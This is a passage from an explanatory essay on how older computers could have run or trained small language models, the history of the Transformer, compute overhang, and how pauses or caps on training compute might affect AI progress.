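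| Processor | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 42 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 MHz 486 | 2.08 | – | – | – |
| 200 MHz Pentium MMX | 15.32 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Pentium II | 39.31 | 1.03 | – | – |
| 667 MHz Pentium III | 80.04 | 2.35 | 0.89 | – |
| 1.7 GHz Pentium M | 331.6 | 11.55 | 4.42 | 1.71 |

Memory explains most of the gaps. The model with 15 million parameters takes up 60 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and Yeo's 486 had only 32.

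These measurements also help check estimates based on the Linpack test. Running the 15-million-parameter model at 0.43 tokens per second takes about 13 million useful FLOP per second. Judging by Dongarra's result for a slower Pentium, the 200 MHz chip could probably do about 28 million on Linpack, so Yeo's program reached a little under half of that. At the same fraction of its Linpack speed, a Pentium 4 from 2001 would take nearly two seconds per token to run the model that ASCI Red could have trained, rather than the 0.85 seconds it would take at full Linpack speed.

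The smallest of these models can only continue children's stories. In *TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3*, maddiedreese, who adapted it, says that it is not meant to behave like an assistant. Tiny 2.1 can answer questions, but its developer admits that it confidently makes false statements about subjects outside its training data, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Mesterséges intelligencia fut DOS alatt* (2026). Tyson (2026) reports in *Dev squeezes an AI language model onto a floppy* that Tiny 2.1 has 367,000 parameters and needs 540 kilobytes of memory.

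Even much larger models can give poor answers. SupraLabs reports that someone ran its 50-million-parameter assistant model on a 1 GHz Athlon processor from around 1999, at 1.3 tokens per second. When the user typed "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the model replied "Open the gate doors, HAL" and then produced disconnected phrases about networks and modules.

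EXO Labs also estimated that Llama 3.2 1B, a modern model with about a billion parameters, would generate 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II, or one every 108 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take three hours. The full model was too big for the computer's 128 megabytes of memory, so the company based its estimate on a test of one part of the model and the time needed to read the rest from disk.

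### Could the same machines have trained these models?

The measured speeds also allow a rough estimate of training time, since training on a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating three. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 260,000-parameter story model would need 5.2 million tokens. The Pentium II could have trained it in about five days, if it did arithmetic as fast in training as in generation. Training the same model on one pass through 500 million tokens of stories would have taken over a year. The 15-million-parameter model would have taken nearly 28 years, even at 20 tokens per parameter.

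The Commodore 64 would have taken almost three years to train Soul Player C64 on 500,000 tokens. It also had too little memory. At eight bytes per parameter, as in dbrll's program, training would have needed about 200 kilobytes, three times what the computer had.

Training an equally small model would have been much more practical on a supercomputer. A Cray-1 running at 30% of its peak speed could have trained the 260,000-parameter story model on 500 million tokens in about six months. But the training stories did not exist then, because they were generated later with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

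## Whether the methods could have been found without later hardware

The old machines in these experiments ran methods that people had developed later, on much faster computers. Researchers in 1990 or 2005 would have had to find the methods with the computers they had. How far they could have got depends on which ideas already existed and how much computing it took to develop the rest.

### What researchers already knew

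The table lists the main steps towards today's language models. Most of the early dates come from MIT FutureTech, and many of the later ones come from *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025).

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Claude Shannon predicts English text from the words before it and introduces the measure behind today's loss |
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt invents the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that can learn |
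| Mid-1980s | Backpropagation, which several people had discovered earlier, comes into general use |
| 1990 | Jeffrey Elman proposes using a recurrent network to predict the next word |
| 1991 | Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes fast weight programmers, close relatives of the Transformer |
| 1997 | Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber publish the LSTM |
| 2003 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues beat word-counting models with a neural network |
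| 2014–2016 | Researchers introduce the Adam optimiser, attention, modern tokenisers, residual connections and layer normalisation |
| 2017 | Google researchers combine most of these in the Transformer |
| 2020 | OpenAI publishes scaling laws for language models |

Elman's network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It is hard to train because corrections usually shrink as backpropagation carries them back through the text. If each step halves a correction, only about a millionth of it reaches a word 20 places back. The LSTM reduces this problem by adding new information to its memory instead of recomputing the whole memory at every word.

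Schmidhuber's network of 1991 was closer to a Transformer. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, now called the key, the value and the query. It stores the word by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key and adding the resulting grid to its memory. To read the memory, it multiplies the grid by the current query, which gives:

output = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + …

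Here k₁·q is a score for how well the first word's key matches the current query, and v₁ is that word's value. Each earlier word therefore contributes in proportion to its score. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this calculation is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the Transformer's attention.

The full Transformer first puts the scores through a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This makes it much better at picking out one word from many. Suppose 1,000 earlier words have a score of 1 and the one that matters has a score of 10. The important word gets about 1% of the total weight in the 1991 network and 89% with softmax.

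Irie and Gershman say that networks without softmax do much worse in practice, but that fairly small changes, such as letting old memories fade, improve them. The xLSTM, which matched or beat Transformers in its developers' tests, uses a memory of this kind. A competitive design may therefore have been only a few changes away from the one Schmidhuber described in 1991, although the xLSTM also uses residual connections and normalisation from later work.

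By 2003, researchers also had direct evidence that neural networks could model language well. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) represented each word by a list of numbers that the network learned during training. The network could then apply what it learned about "king" to similar words such as "queen". They trained their largest network on 14 million words of news. Five passes through the text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

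The network, combined with a model that counted three-word sequences, had a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best model based only on counts. That was a modest improvement for three weeks of work. The whole run took only about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, judging by the size of the network. The Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world, could in principle have done that many operations in under seven minutes at 30% utilisation.

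### The case that hardware was the limit

MIT FutureTech argues that hardware held back AI more than anything else did over the past 70 years, and that ideas and data depend on hardware. In its account, faster computers would have produced impressive results sooner, which would have shown researchers which directions were promising and attracted more people and money. Cheap computers also let millions of people write text online. The group quotes a 1990 review by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote that slow computers kept neural networks relatively small.

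Researchers with earlier hardware would have had less reason to invent some of these methods. Residual connections let information skip past layers, which makes networks with many layers much easier to train. A researcher whose computer could train only two layers would have had little reason to invent them. The Transformer would also have been less attractive before parallel chips, because much of its training speed comes from running on them.

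Slow hardware explains less well why backpropagation did not come into general use until the mid-1980s. A PDP-11 from the 1970s can train a tiny Transformer by backpropagation in 5.5 minutes, so computers of that time were fast enough to show that the method worked on small problems. MIT FutureTech compiled its list of early ideas with hindsight, whereas researchers in the 1960s had many other ideas and could not know which ones would matter.

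### The case that confidence was the limit

For decades most AI researchers considered neural networks less promising than programs that followed explicit rules. Even people who worked on neural networks misjudged what was holding them back. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading supporters, recalled thinking that his group did not have quite the right algorithms, when "it was mainly a question of scale". *AI's Scale*, by the sociologist MacKenzie (2026), quotes this remark and also quotes Sam Altman describing the OpenAI founders' belief in scale as almost "religious". The founders held this belief in 2015, more than four years before the company published measurements to support it.

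Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, has said that the ideas already existed and that researchers lacked data, computing power and "conviction". In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern uses this remark to explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 before its richer rivals. Google and DeepMind had the hardware and staff, but did not believe that simply making a language model larger would achieve so much. Gwern thinks even recurrent networks would probably have worked, if anyone had been willing to risk enough computing power on them.

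Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which uses case studies of nine language models including GPT-3, supports part of this account. It concludes that DeepMind and Google mainly lacked the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with scale, while most other developers mainly lacked enough computing power and, after that, people with the right expertise.

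Dynomight combines the two explanations. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the moon, engineers knew the physics and everyone understood the goal, so the government could justify an enormous investment. Nobody could have justified such an investment in language models in 2000. Instead, researchers tried more demanding models as computing became cheaper. Some results were promising and attracted more people, whose ideas led to better results, which attracted more money. On this account, cheaper computing sped up this whole cycle as well as lowering the cost of each experiment.

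The Earth Simulator was fast enough, but it made little difference, partly because the researchers who might have invented better language models did not have it. Bengio's group had 40 ordinary processors. At the speed of their 2003 run, they would have needed about 550 years to do the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training reported in the Transformer paper, while the Earth Simulator would have needed about six weeks. The computers that ordinary researchers could use freely probably mattered more for discovering new methods than the fastest ones did.

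### How hard the Transformer was to invent

Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches an imaginary history in which each step fixes an obvious weakness in the one before. It begins with a model that counts short word sequences. The counts give no information about sequences absent from the training text, so the next step is to represent words as lists of numbers, as Bengio and colleagues did, so that what the model learns about one word also applies to similar words.

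The resulting network can process only a few words at a time, and its number of parameters grows quickly if every position has a separate set. A convolution avoids this growth by applying the same small pattern detector at each position in the text. But information from a distant word then has to pass through many layers, and some of it gets lost. Although a layer that mixes all the words together connects them directly, if its mixing weights are fixed, it cannot adapt to whether "bank" means a river bank or an investment bank.

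The remaining step is to calculate the weights from the words themselves, so that the words determine how much each one draws on every other. Gwern calls going from a local version of this idea to the Transformer's keys, values and queries the "single trickiest step". He suggests that a researcher might first have tried picking out just a few earlier words, and then asked why not use the others too. After that, the network needs a way to represent word order, and various refinements to make it train well.

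None of these steps requires advanced mathematics, and Schmidhuber had already used something like keys, values and queries in 1991. But Gwern's sequence is a teaching exercise written after the Transformer was known, and he notes that the Transformer actually came out of a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the intermediate designs in the sequence, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixer, appeared only in 2019 and 2021, after the Transformer. A researcher in 1995 would have faced many other plausible next steps at each stage, and would have needed experiments to choose between them.

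### How much computing the innovations took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation went into the experiments behind 36 innovations used in the main training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

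About half of the innovations used no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. The Transformer's inventors used a single computer with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, which had a combined speed of 85 trillion FLOP per second. That is about 2.4 times the Earth Simulator's Linpack speed and less than a third of BlueGene/L's.

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training. Most of these are ways to divide work among large numbers of chips, and their developers needed fast hardware to test them. The table uses Barnett's estimates for the other 27 to show how many would each have taken a year or less on an old supercomputer at 30% utilisation.

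| Machine | Innovations within reach, out of 27 | Newly within reach |
|---|---|---|
| CM-5 (1993) | 0 | – |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 2 | Byte-pair encoding, a common type of tokeniser |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 6 | The Transformer and the AdamW optimiser |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 12 | SwiGLU, a newer activation function |
| Roadrunner (2008) | 15 | Removing duplicate lines from web text |
| Titan (2012) | 25 | The Chinchilla scaling laws |

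These figures could be too high or too low. They leave out failed experiments and the earlier research each paper built on, and these omissions could be large. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about 49 million dollars on computing for GPT-3, including trial and error, but only 12 million on the final training run. Inventing a new method probably involves even more failures than scaling up a known one.

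On the other hand, researchers often use more computing power than they need because they have it. The computation used to develop the innovations in Barnett's list grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than hardware became cheaper. With less computing power, researchers could have used smaller models and stopped bad runs sooner. The Chinchilla team used about 10²³ FLOP to find a rule for the best balance between parameters and training text, but finding a cruder rule would have taken much less computation.

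### Methods that look poor in small tests

Small experiments are less useful when a method's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew in this way, and Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales. A researcher with a slow computer could have tried something like a Transformer, seen it perform worse than a simpler network, and reasonably given up.

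Even good results could discourage researchers. On about a million words of text, the neural network of Bengio and colleagues did 24% better than the best counting model. On 14 million words, its lead fell to about 8%. An observer might have concluded that with enough text, counting models would catch up. The larger network was still improving when they stopped training it, but continuing would have taken more weeks on the cluster.

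Researchers can notice that a method is promising at a much smaller scale than GPT-3's. ASCI Red could have trained the smaller version of the original Transformer in about four months, and that version already beat the best earlier translation system. But small experiments could not have revealed how capable a much larger model would become. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which Gwern says surprised most people who had seen GPT-2.

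### A message from the future

If people mainly lacked confidence, a very short message might have been enough. Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remembers only one thing about language models, that a statistical model trained with 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text can write usefully. He thinks people there would build such models earlier than we did, but considers it debatable whether they would manage it with 2005 computers.

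The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar point about the atomic bomb. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he wrote that the most important secret was that a bomb was possible, and that scientists who know a problem has an answer are about halfway to finding it. But physicists who learned of the bomb in 1945 already understood nuclear fission, while language researchers in 2005 knew much less about what they would have to build.

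The response to GPT-3 is more direct evidence. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published its results, and Meta matched GPT-3 after 23 months. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the development of similar models more than anything else did. However, these companies also had the Transformer, a detailed paper about GPT-3 and, in many cases, free software for training large models. Their speed suggests how much a convincing demonstration helps people who already know the methods, but it is weak evidence of how quickly someone could find the methods after reading one sentence.

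The message does not specify what kind of statistical model to build. Google already valued large amounts of text in 2006, but it used a trillion words to count word sequences. The figure of 10²¹ FLOP would still have been a useful clue, because it allows a billion operations for each of a trillion words, far more than counting needs. A careful reader might have guessed that the model had to be a large neural network, and the obvious candidate in 2005 was the LSTM. If the extrapolated curves for LSTMs are roughly right, ten months on BlueGene/L would have produced a model somewhat weaker than GPT-2. That might still have been impressive enough to start dynomight's cycle of results and investment.

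The message's value would have depended heavily on when it arrived. In 1993, a CM-5 would have needed about 1,750 years to do 10²¹ FLOP. In 2005, acting on the message would have required persuading a nuclear weapons laboratory to give up the world's fastest computer for months, with no guarantee that the first attempt would work. By 2012, about 70 gaming PCs could have done the computation in a year, and their graphics cards would have cost around 20,000 dollars, so many university groups could have afforded more than one attempt. A message about scale would probably not have been enough to produce GPT-2 in 2005, but in 2012 it could plausibly have led to GPT-2 several years before its actual release in 2019.

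## What this implies about unused capacity in present hardware

The computers of the 2000s had capacity that nobody then knew how to use. BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 fourteen years before OpenAI released it. If present computers have similar unused capacity, a new method could make AI much more capable without new chips. AI safety researchers call this situation a hardware overhang or compute overhang, but they use both terms loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends defining the term at every use, because its author asked several friends what the term meant and got different answers.

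Two meanings of "overhang" matter most. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which methods lag behind hardware, so a better algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing machines. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, describes a case in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first works out how to build one. A lag in methods is hard to measure because it depends on methods nobody has found yet. It is much easier to estimate how many copies of an AI system existing chips could run.

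### Running copies on the training hardware

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. The compute used for training is therefore enough to process about 3D tokens afterwards. If training lasts t seconds and each copy of the model processes r tokens per second, the same hardware can run about 3D/(rt) copies at once.

If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP to train, it processed about 110 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. BlueGene/L would have needed 138 days to train it at 30% utilisation. In the next 138 days, it could have run the trained model on 330 billion tokens, or 28,000 per second. That is enough for 2,800 copies at ten tokens per second each, about twice as fast as most people read.

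The largest AI data centre in 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity in August at the equivalent of 1.11 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the data centre could do 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5.3 trillion parameters on 107 trillion tokens. The data centre could then process 41 million tokens per second, enough to run about four million copies of the model at once.

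The table compares this with the models that a year of training would have produced on older machines.

| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second after training | Copies at ten tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 3.5 million | 7 | Less than one |
| CM-5 (1993) | 69 million | 130 | 13 |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 4.7 billion | 9,000 | 900 |
| Titan (2012) | 38 billion | 70,000 | 7,000 |
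| Colossus 2 (2026) | 5.3 trillion | 41 million | 4.1 million |

The number of copies grows because larger computers train on more text. With compute-optimal training and a fixed training time, a hundred times more compute gives ten times as many copies. Developers who train a smaller model on more text can run even more copies.

Other estimates are similar. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post from April 2024, starts from the 24,000 GPUs that Meta used to train a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. If each GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second and each copy of the model needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model would be able to run "millions of instances" of it.

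These figures count only arithmetic, but memory can run out first. A running copy of GPT-2 stores two lists of 1,600 numbers in each of its 48 layers for every token in view. For 1,024 tokens, that takes about 315 megabytes at two bytes per number. The 2,800 copies on BlueGene/L could share one three-gigabyte set of parameters, but they would need about 880 gigabytes of working memory. A commenter on the 2024 post calculated that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion parameters might need ten million GPUs, even if each copy's working memory were only 1% of the model's size.

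Another commenter estimated from market prices that chips generate text three to ten times less efficiently than they read it. On that basis, Colossus 2 could run 400,000 to 1.4 million copies writing continuously. Chip designers have been easing these limits. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that all AI chips shipped through 2027 would together have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models.

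The value of these copies depends on what one copy can do. Thousands of copies of GPT-2 would have produced a lot of unreliable text in 2005. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about seven million, but only for tasks the models could already do. Long reasoning also reduces how much work the copies can do. If each task takes a thousand times as many tokens, four million copies can complete only as many tasks as 4,000 copies could without the extra reasoning.

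The chips are also already in use. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) found that rents for four-year-old H100s were rising because customers wanted every available chip. A company with a powerful new model would have to take chips away from other work to run millions of copies.

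### The past overhang in years

We can measure how many years methods lagged behind hardware by taking the year developers reached a capability and subtracting the year a computer first had enough power to reach it with modern methods. The result depends on what training text and machines we assume a team could have used.

| Capability | Reached | Earliest hardware | Gap | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
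| Classifying text nearly as well as BERT | 2018 | ASCI Red, 1997 | 21 years | Several passes through a collection like IBM's |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 17 years | Text as good as nanochat's |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 14 years | A crawl of the web, and as much compute as GPT-2 took |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 70 gaming PCs, 2012 | 7 years | A university's budget |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Titan, 2012 | 8 years | A large web crawl and a year of the whole machine |

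For GPT-2, the gap is between 7 and 17 years. The longest estimate depends on text that a later language model helped to select. All the estimates leave out trial and error, and OpenAI probably spent about four times as much on computing for GPT-3 as the final training run cost. If GPT-2 had needed four times its final compute, a team would have had to wait for the Roadrunner supercomputer in 2008 to finish within a year, which makes the gap 11 years. For training on a supercomputer with web text, 11 to 14 years seems the fairest range.

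The gap for GPT-3 is shorter because OpenAI trained it with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. The speed of the fastest supercomputer grew only about 1.8-fold a year between BlueGene/L and Titan. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have been catching up with the hardware.

Much of the past gap therefore came from how people used the fastest computers. In 2005 BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, whereas AI companies now use the largest data centres. If the laboratory had used it to train language models, part of the gap would have disappeared without further improvement in methods. AI companies cannot get the same kind of gain now, because they already use the world's fastest computers.

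### Does a past gap predict another one?

Improvements to chess programs also let them use old hardware roughly 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke guesses that future algorithms will improve the use of present hardware by a similar amount. This is reasonable if chess and language models are typical, but we chose both examples after seeing them succeed. A fair test would also include problems on which decades of work brought only small gains.

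Better text explains much of the progress in language models, and a new algorithm would not by itself supply better text. In the 2026 experiment with small models, better text reduced the compute needed about three times as much as better training recipes did. Companies can pay experts to write better text or have models generate it, but both take time. Gains from text are therefore more likely to come gradually than suddenly.

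The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so it would have brought much smaller gains on a Cray-1 than on a modern supercomputer. Past computers therefore had less unused capacity than the efficiency gains at modern scale suggest. But if someone now finds a method whose performance improves faster with compute than the Transformer's, its largest gains would come on the largest present computers.

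Researchers can now more easily find methods that look poor in small tests but do well in large ones. Training the larger version of the original Transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in about a twentieth of a second at 40% utilisation. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's each month. Researchers no longer have to wait years for a computer large enough to show such a method's advantage, although someone still has to think of the method and persuade a company to test it.

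Byrnes does not think the history of language models points to much unused capacity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts two views of machine learning. The first is that researchers working on an approach soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The second is that thousands of person-years of further work can make the same approach many times more efficient. Byrnes thinks language models give weak support to the first view, because by his estimate the core learning method has improved fairly little since the Transformer. He expects a large jump in efficiency only from a different kind of AI.

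### The argument from the brain

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, bases this expectation on the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with broadly similar structures. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the cortex uses one general learning algorithm for vision, language, movement and reasoning. The algorithm must also be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is small. People with this same brain design learned to do science and build rockets, which evolution could not have directly prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that a powerful, fairly simple learning algorithm exists and that nobody has discovered it yet.

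He then guesses, more boldly, that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level abilities at human speed. The training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. With Chinchilla as the comparison, that is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which BlueGene/L could have done in under three months. If he is right, computers have been fast enough for human-level AI since at least 2005, a much larger overhang than the one for GPT-2.

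Less extreme estimates still leave a large gap. In the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-3, which answered 43.9% of MMLU questions correctly. If the estimate is right, a person learns to run a business or do research with about the same amount. Both the commenter's estimate and Byrnes's depend on converting the activity of neurons into arithmetic operations, and nobody knows the right conversion. Byrnes calls his figure a guess and does not defend it in the post.

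Critics also question whether the cortex uses a much better algorithm. One commenter points out that several recent designs, including xLSTM and Mamba, match the Transformer but do not greatly outperform it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. The commenter also cites Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. Another replies that the bottleneck could belong to the whole approach, so a different approach might avoid it. Comparing a few similar designs can't settle this.

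Even if the brain uses a better algorithm, people may not find it soon. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that people could have had much earlier. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved when he wrote, and notes that proofs that look simple afterwards are often hard to find. He expects language models to help find new kinds of AI only in the way earlier research software did. If language models can find better learning algorithms themselves, the unused capacity may soon be used.

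Like McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, the brain argument may show that a better program exists without showing how hard it is to find. *Taboo "compute overhang"* makes a similar point in the comments, where its author argues that very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods, so forecasts should depend on the methods people are likely to have.

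### Would a pause lead to a sharper jump?

Some people want governments to stop the largest training runs, at least for a time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power. Critics worry that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could scale up at once when it ended, leaving safety researchers and society less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

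A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that the jump after three years could be about 32,000-fold. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms might give another factor of 64, and doubling budgets every year would give a factor of 8.

The commenter's estimate for chips looks too high. Byrnes cites a rise of about 30% a year in computing power per dollar, or a factor of only 2.2 over three years. With the commenter's assumed growth in budgets, developers could then afford training runs 18 times larger, rather than the 512 times implied by the commenter's figures. Without a pause, the largest runs would grow fivefold a year, or 125 times over the same period. A pause would therefore probably leave developers behind the old trend at first, although the sudden increase when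 it ended could still be dangerous.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that even this increase would be smaller than critics expect. During a pause, chip companies would have less reason to build factories or develop new chips, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work would also have to be done in order, so developers could not do it all at once after the pause. Safety researchers would lose time with advanced models only if developers then went through the same stages faster than they would have without a pause.

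The best reply is that a ban on large training runs would probably still allow people to run existing models, which also requires chips, and allow researchers to improve algorithms in smaller experiments. By 2026 the growth of agents had strengthened this reply, since Second Thoughts attributes much of the chip shortage to them and they would still need chips during a pause in training. But Second Thoughts also cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory production this year, which weakens the reply, because a ban that also reduced the use of AI would affect chip production much more than it would have in 2023.

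There are few historical examples of such a jump. Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, 2023). The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War largely stopped progress in 1939, and significant gains resumed only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

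Heninger suggests several reasons such cases are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. In 1974, for instance, scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt the following year. Investors and skilled workers may also move elsewhere during a ban, and suppliers lose an important customer.

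A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. The land speed record fits this explanation, because aircraft makers kept improving jet engines while nobody was using them to set records on land. The explanation suggests that a jump is most likely when the main input has other large customers. Chips do have other large customers, but AI companies buy far more chips than racing drivers ever bought jet engines.

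The boom that followed ChatGPT also suggests how fast developers can use up slack. According to Second Thoughts, the industry was already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT's release in 2022, mostly for games, and its factories could easily switch to AI chips. AI computing capacity then grew a thousandfold between early 2022 and May 2026, or about fivefold a year. Even at that rate, the expansion took more than four years. Developers could move much faster after a pause if the chips were already installed in data centres.

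Developers would still need to learn how to use the spare hardware. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens when a pause in AI development ends. In one, developers return immediately to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at their old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. He expects the outcome to fall between the two, partly because a very large training run goes better if the team has recently completed a smaller one.

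To decide between the models, he asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. The experiment with text and methods from different years gives a rough answer. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the methods and text of 2025 were about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019. If that also held at GPT-4's scale, the older methods and text would have produced a model about as good as one trained today with a fifteenth of the compute. That is still more compute than GPT-3 used, so extra computing power could make up for much of the missing research. However, the experiment was very small compared with GPT-4, so the result may not hold at that scale.

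If Byrnes is right about the brain, a pause on large training runs would miss the main danger. He expects the new kind of AI to need so little hardware that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train it. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful. To prevent this kind of jump, a pause would have to cover small experiments with new algorithms, which he considers almost impossible to regulate.

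For jumps that require large computers, how a limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Stein-Perlman points out that a limit causes no jump if it stays in place and nobody can evade it. If governments want to lift the limit, he suggests raising it gradually or requiring safety tests for large runs, so that developers can't use all the accumulated hardware at once.

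## How long limits on computing power could delay capable systems

While a limit on training compute is in force, researchers can keep looking for methods that need less of it. Suppose that training some system would take C* FLOP with today's methods, and that a law caps training runs at C FLOP. If methods become g times as efficient every year, the system needs C*/g after one year and C*/g² after two. The number of years until it fits under the cap is:

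t = ln(C*/C) / ln(g)

The Colossus 2 data centre could do 10²⁷ FLOP in under a month. If a system needs that much and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap is 1,000 times too low. With g = 3, the wait is ln(1,000) / ln(3), or 6.3 years. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap 10 times too low | Cap 100 times too low | Cap 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
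| 1.57 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

For a given g, making the cap ten times stricter always adds the same number of years, about two when g is 3. The wait depends much more on g, and estimates of g differ greatly.

The whole wait counts as delay only if a company could train the system today without the cap. Suppose the cap freezes training runs at their present size, and the system would need 1,000 times more computing power with today's methods. Without the cap, runs would grow about fivefold and methods would become three times as efficient each year, so developers could build the system in 2.6 years. With the cap, they could rely only on better methods and would need 6.3 years, so the cap delays the system by 3.7 years.

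### Which rate to use

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the lowest rate in the table, 1.57. It compared text and training recipes from different years at the same training compute, which is the situation under a cap. The rate is probably too low because it leaves out post-training and text written by other models. It also leaves out improvements that mainly make very large training runs possible, but nobody would need those under a cap. The gains from better text might also run out, because most of the collections tested were selected from the same web crawl.

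The NanoGPT speedrun gives almost the same rate, 1.6 times a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives 1.58 times a year between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, based on the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers. But that period includes the invention of the Transformer, and for 2019 to 2023 the same experiments predict a gain of only 2.85 times, or 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a cap on computing power 1,000 times too low would delay capable systems by about 26 years. Speedrun records imply a gain of 6.77 times over the same four years, so the experiments may have missed some improvements. Even so, the length of the delay could depend on whether someone finds another improvement as large as the Transformer.

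The rates of 3 and 10 come from periods when developers were also using more compute each year. The rate of 3 is the usual estimate for the main stage of training, and 10 is Anson Ho's guess with post-training included.

The rate of 60 measures how fast developers match models that already exist. If a cap applied to everyone, there would be no new, stronger models to copy. Developers could still distil models trained before the cap, but Epoch AI notes that distillation only lets them reach a known level of capability with less compute. It does not let them reach a higher level with the same compute. Rates this high are more relevant to a cap that applies to some countries or companies while others continue.

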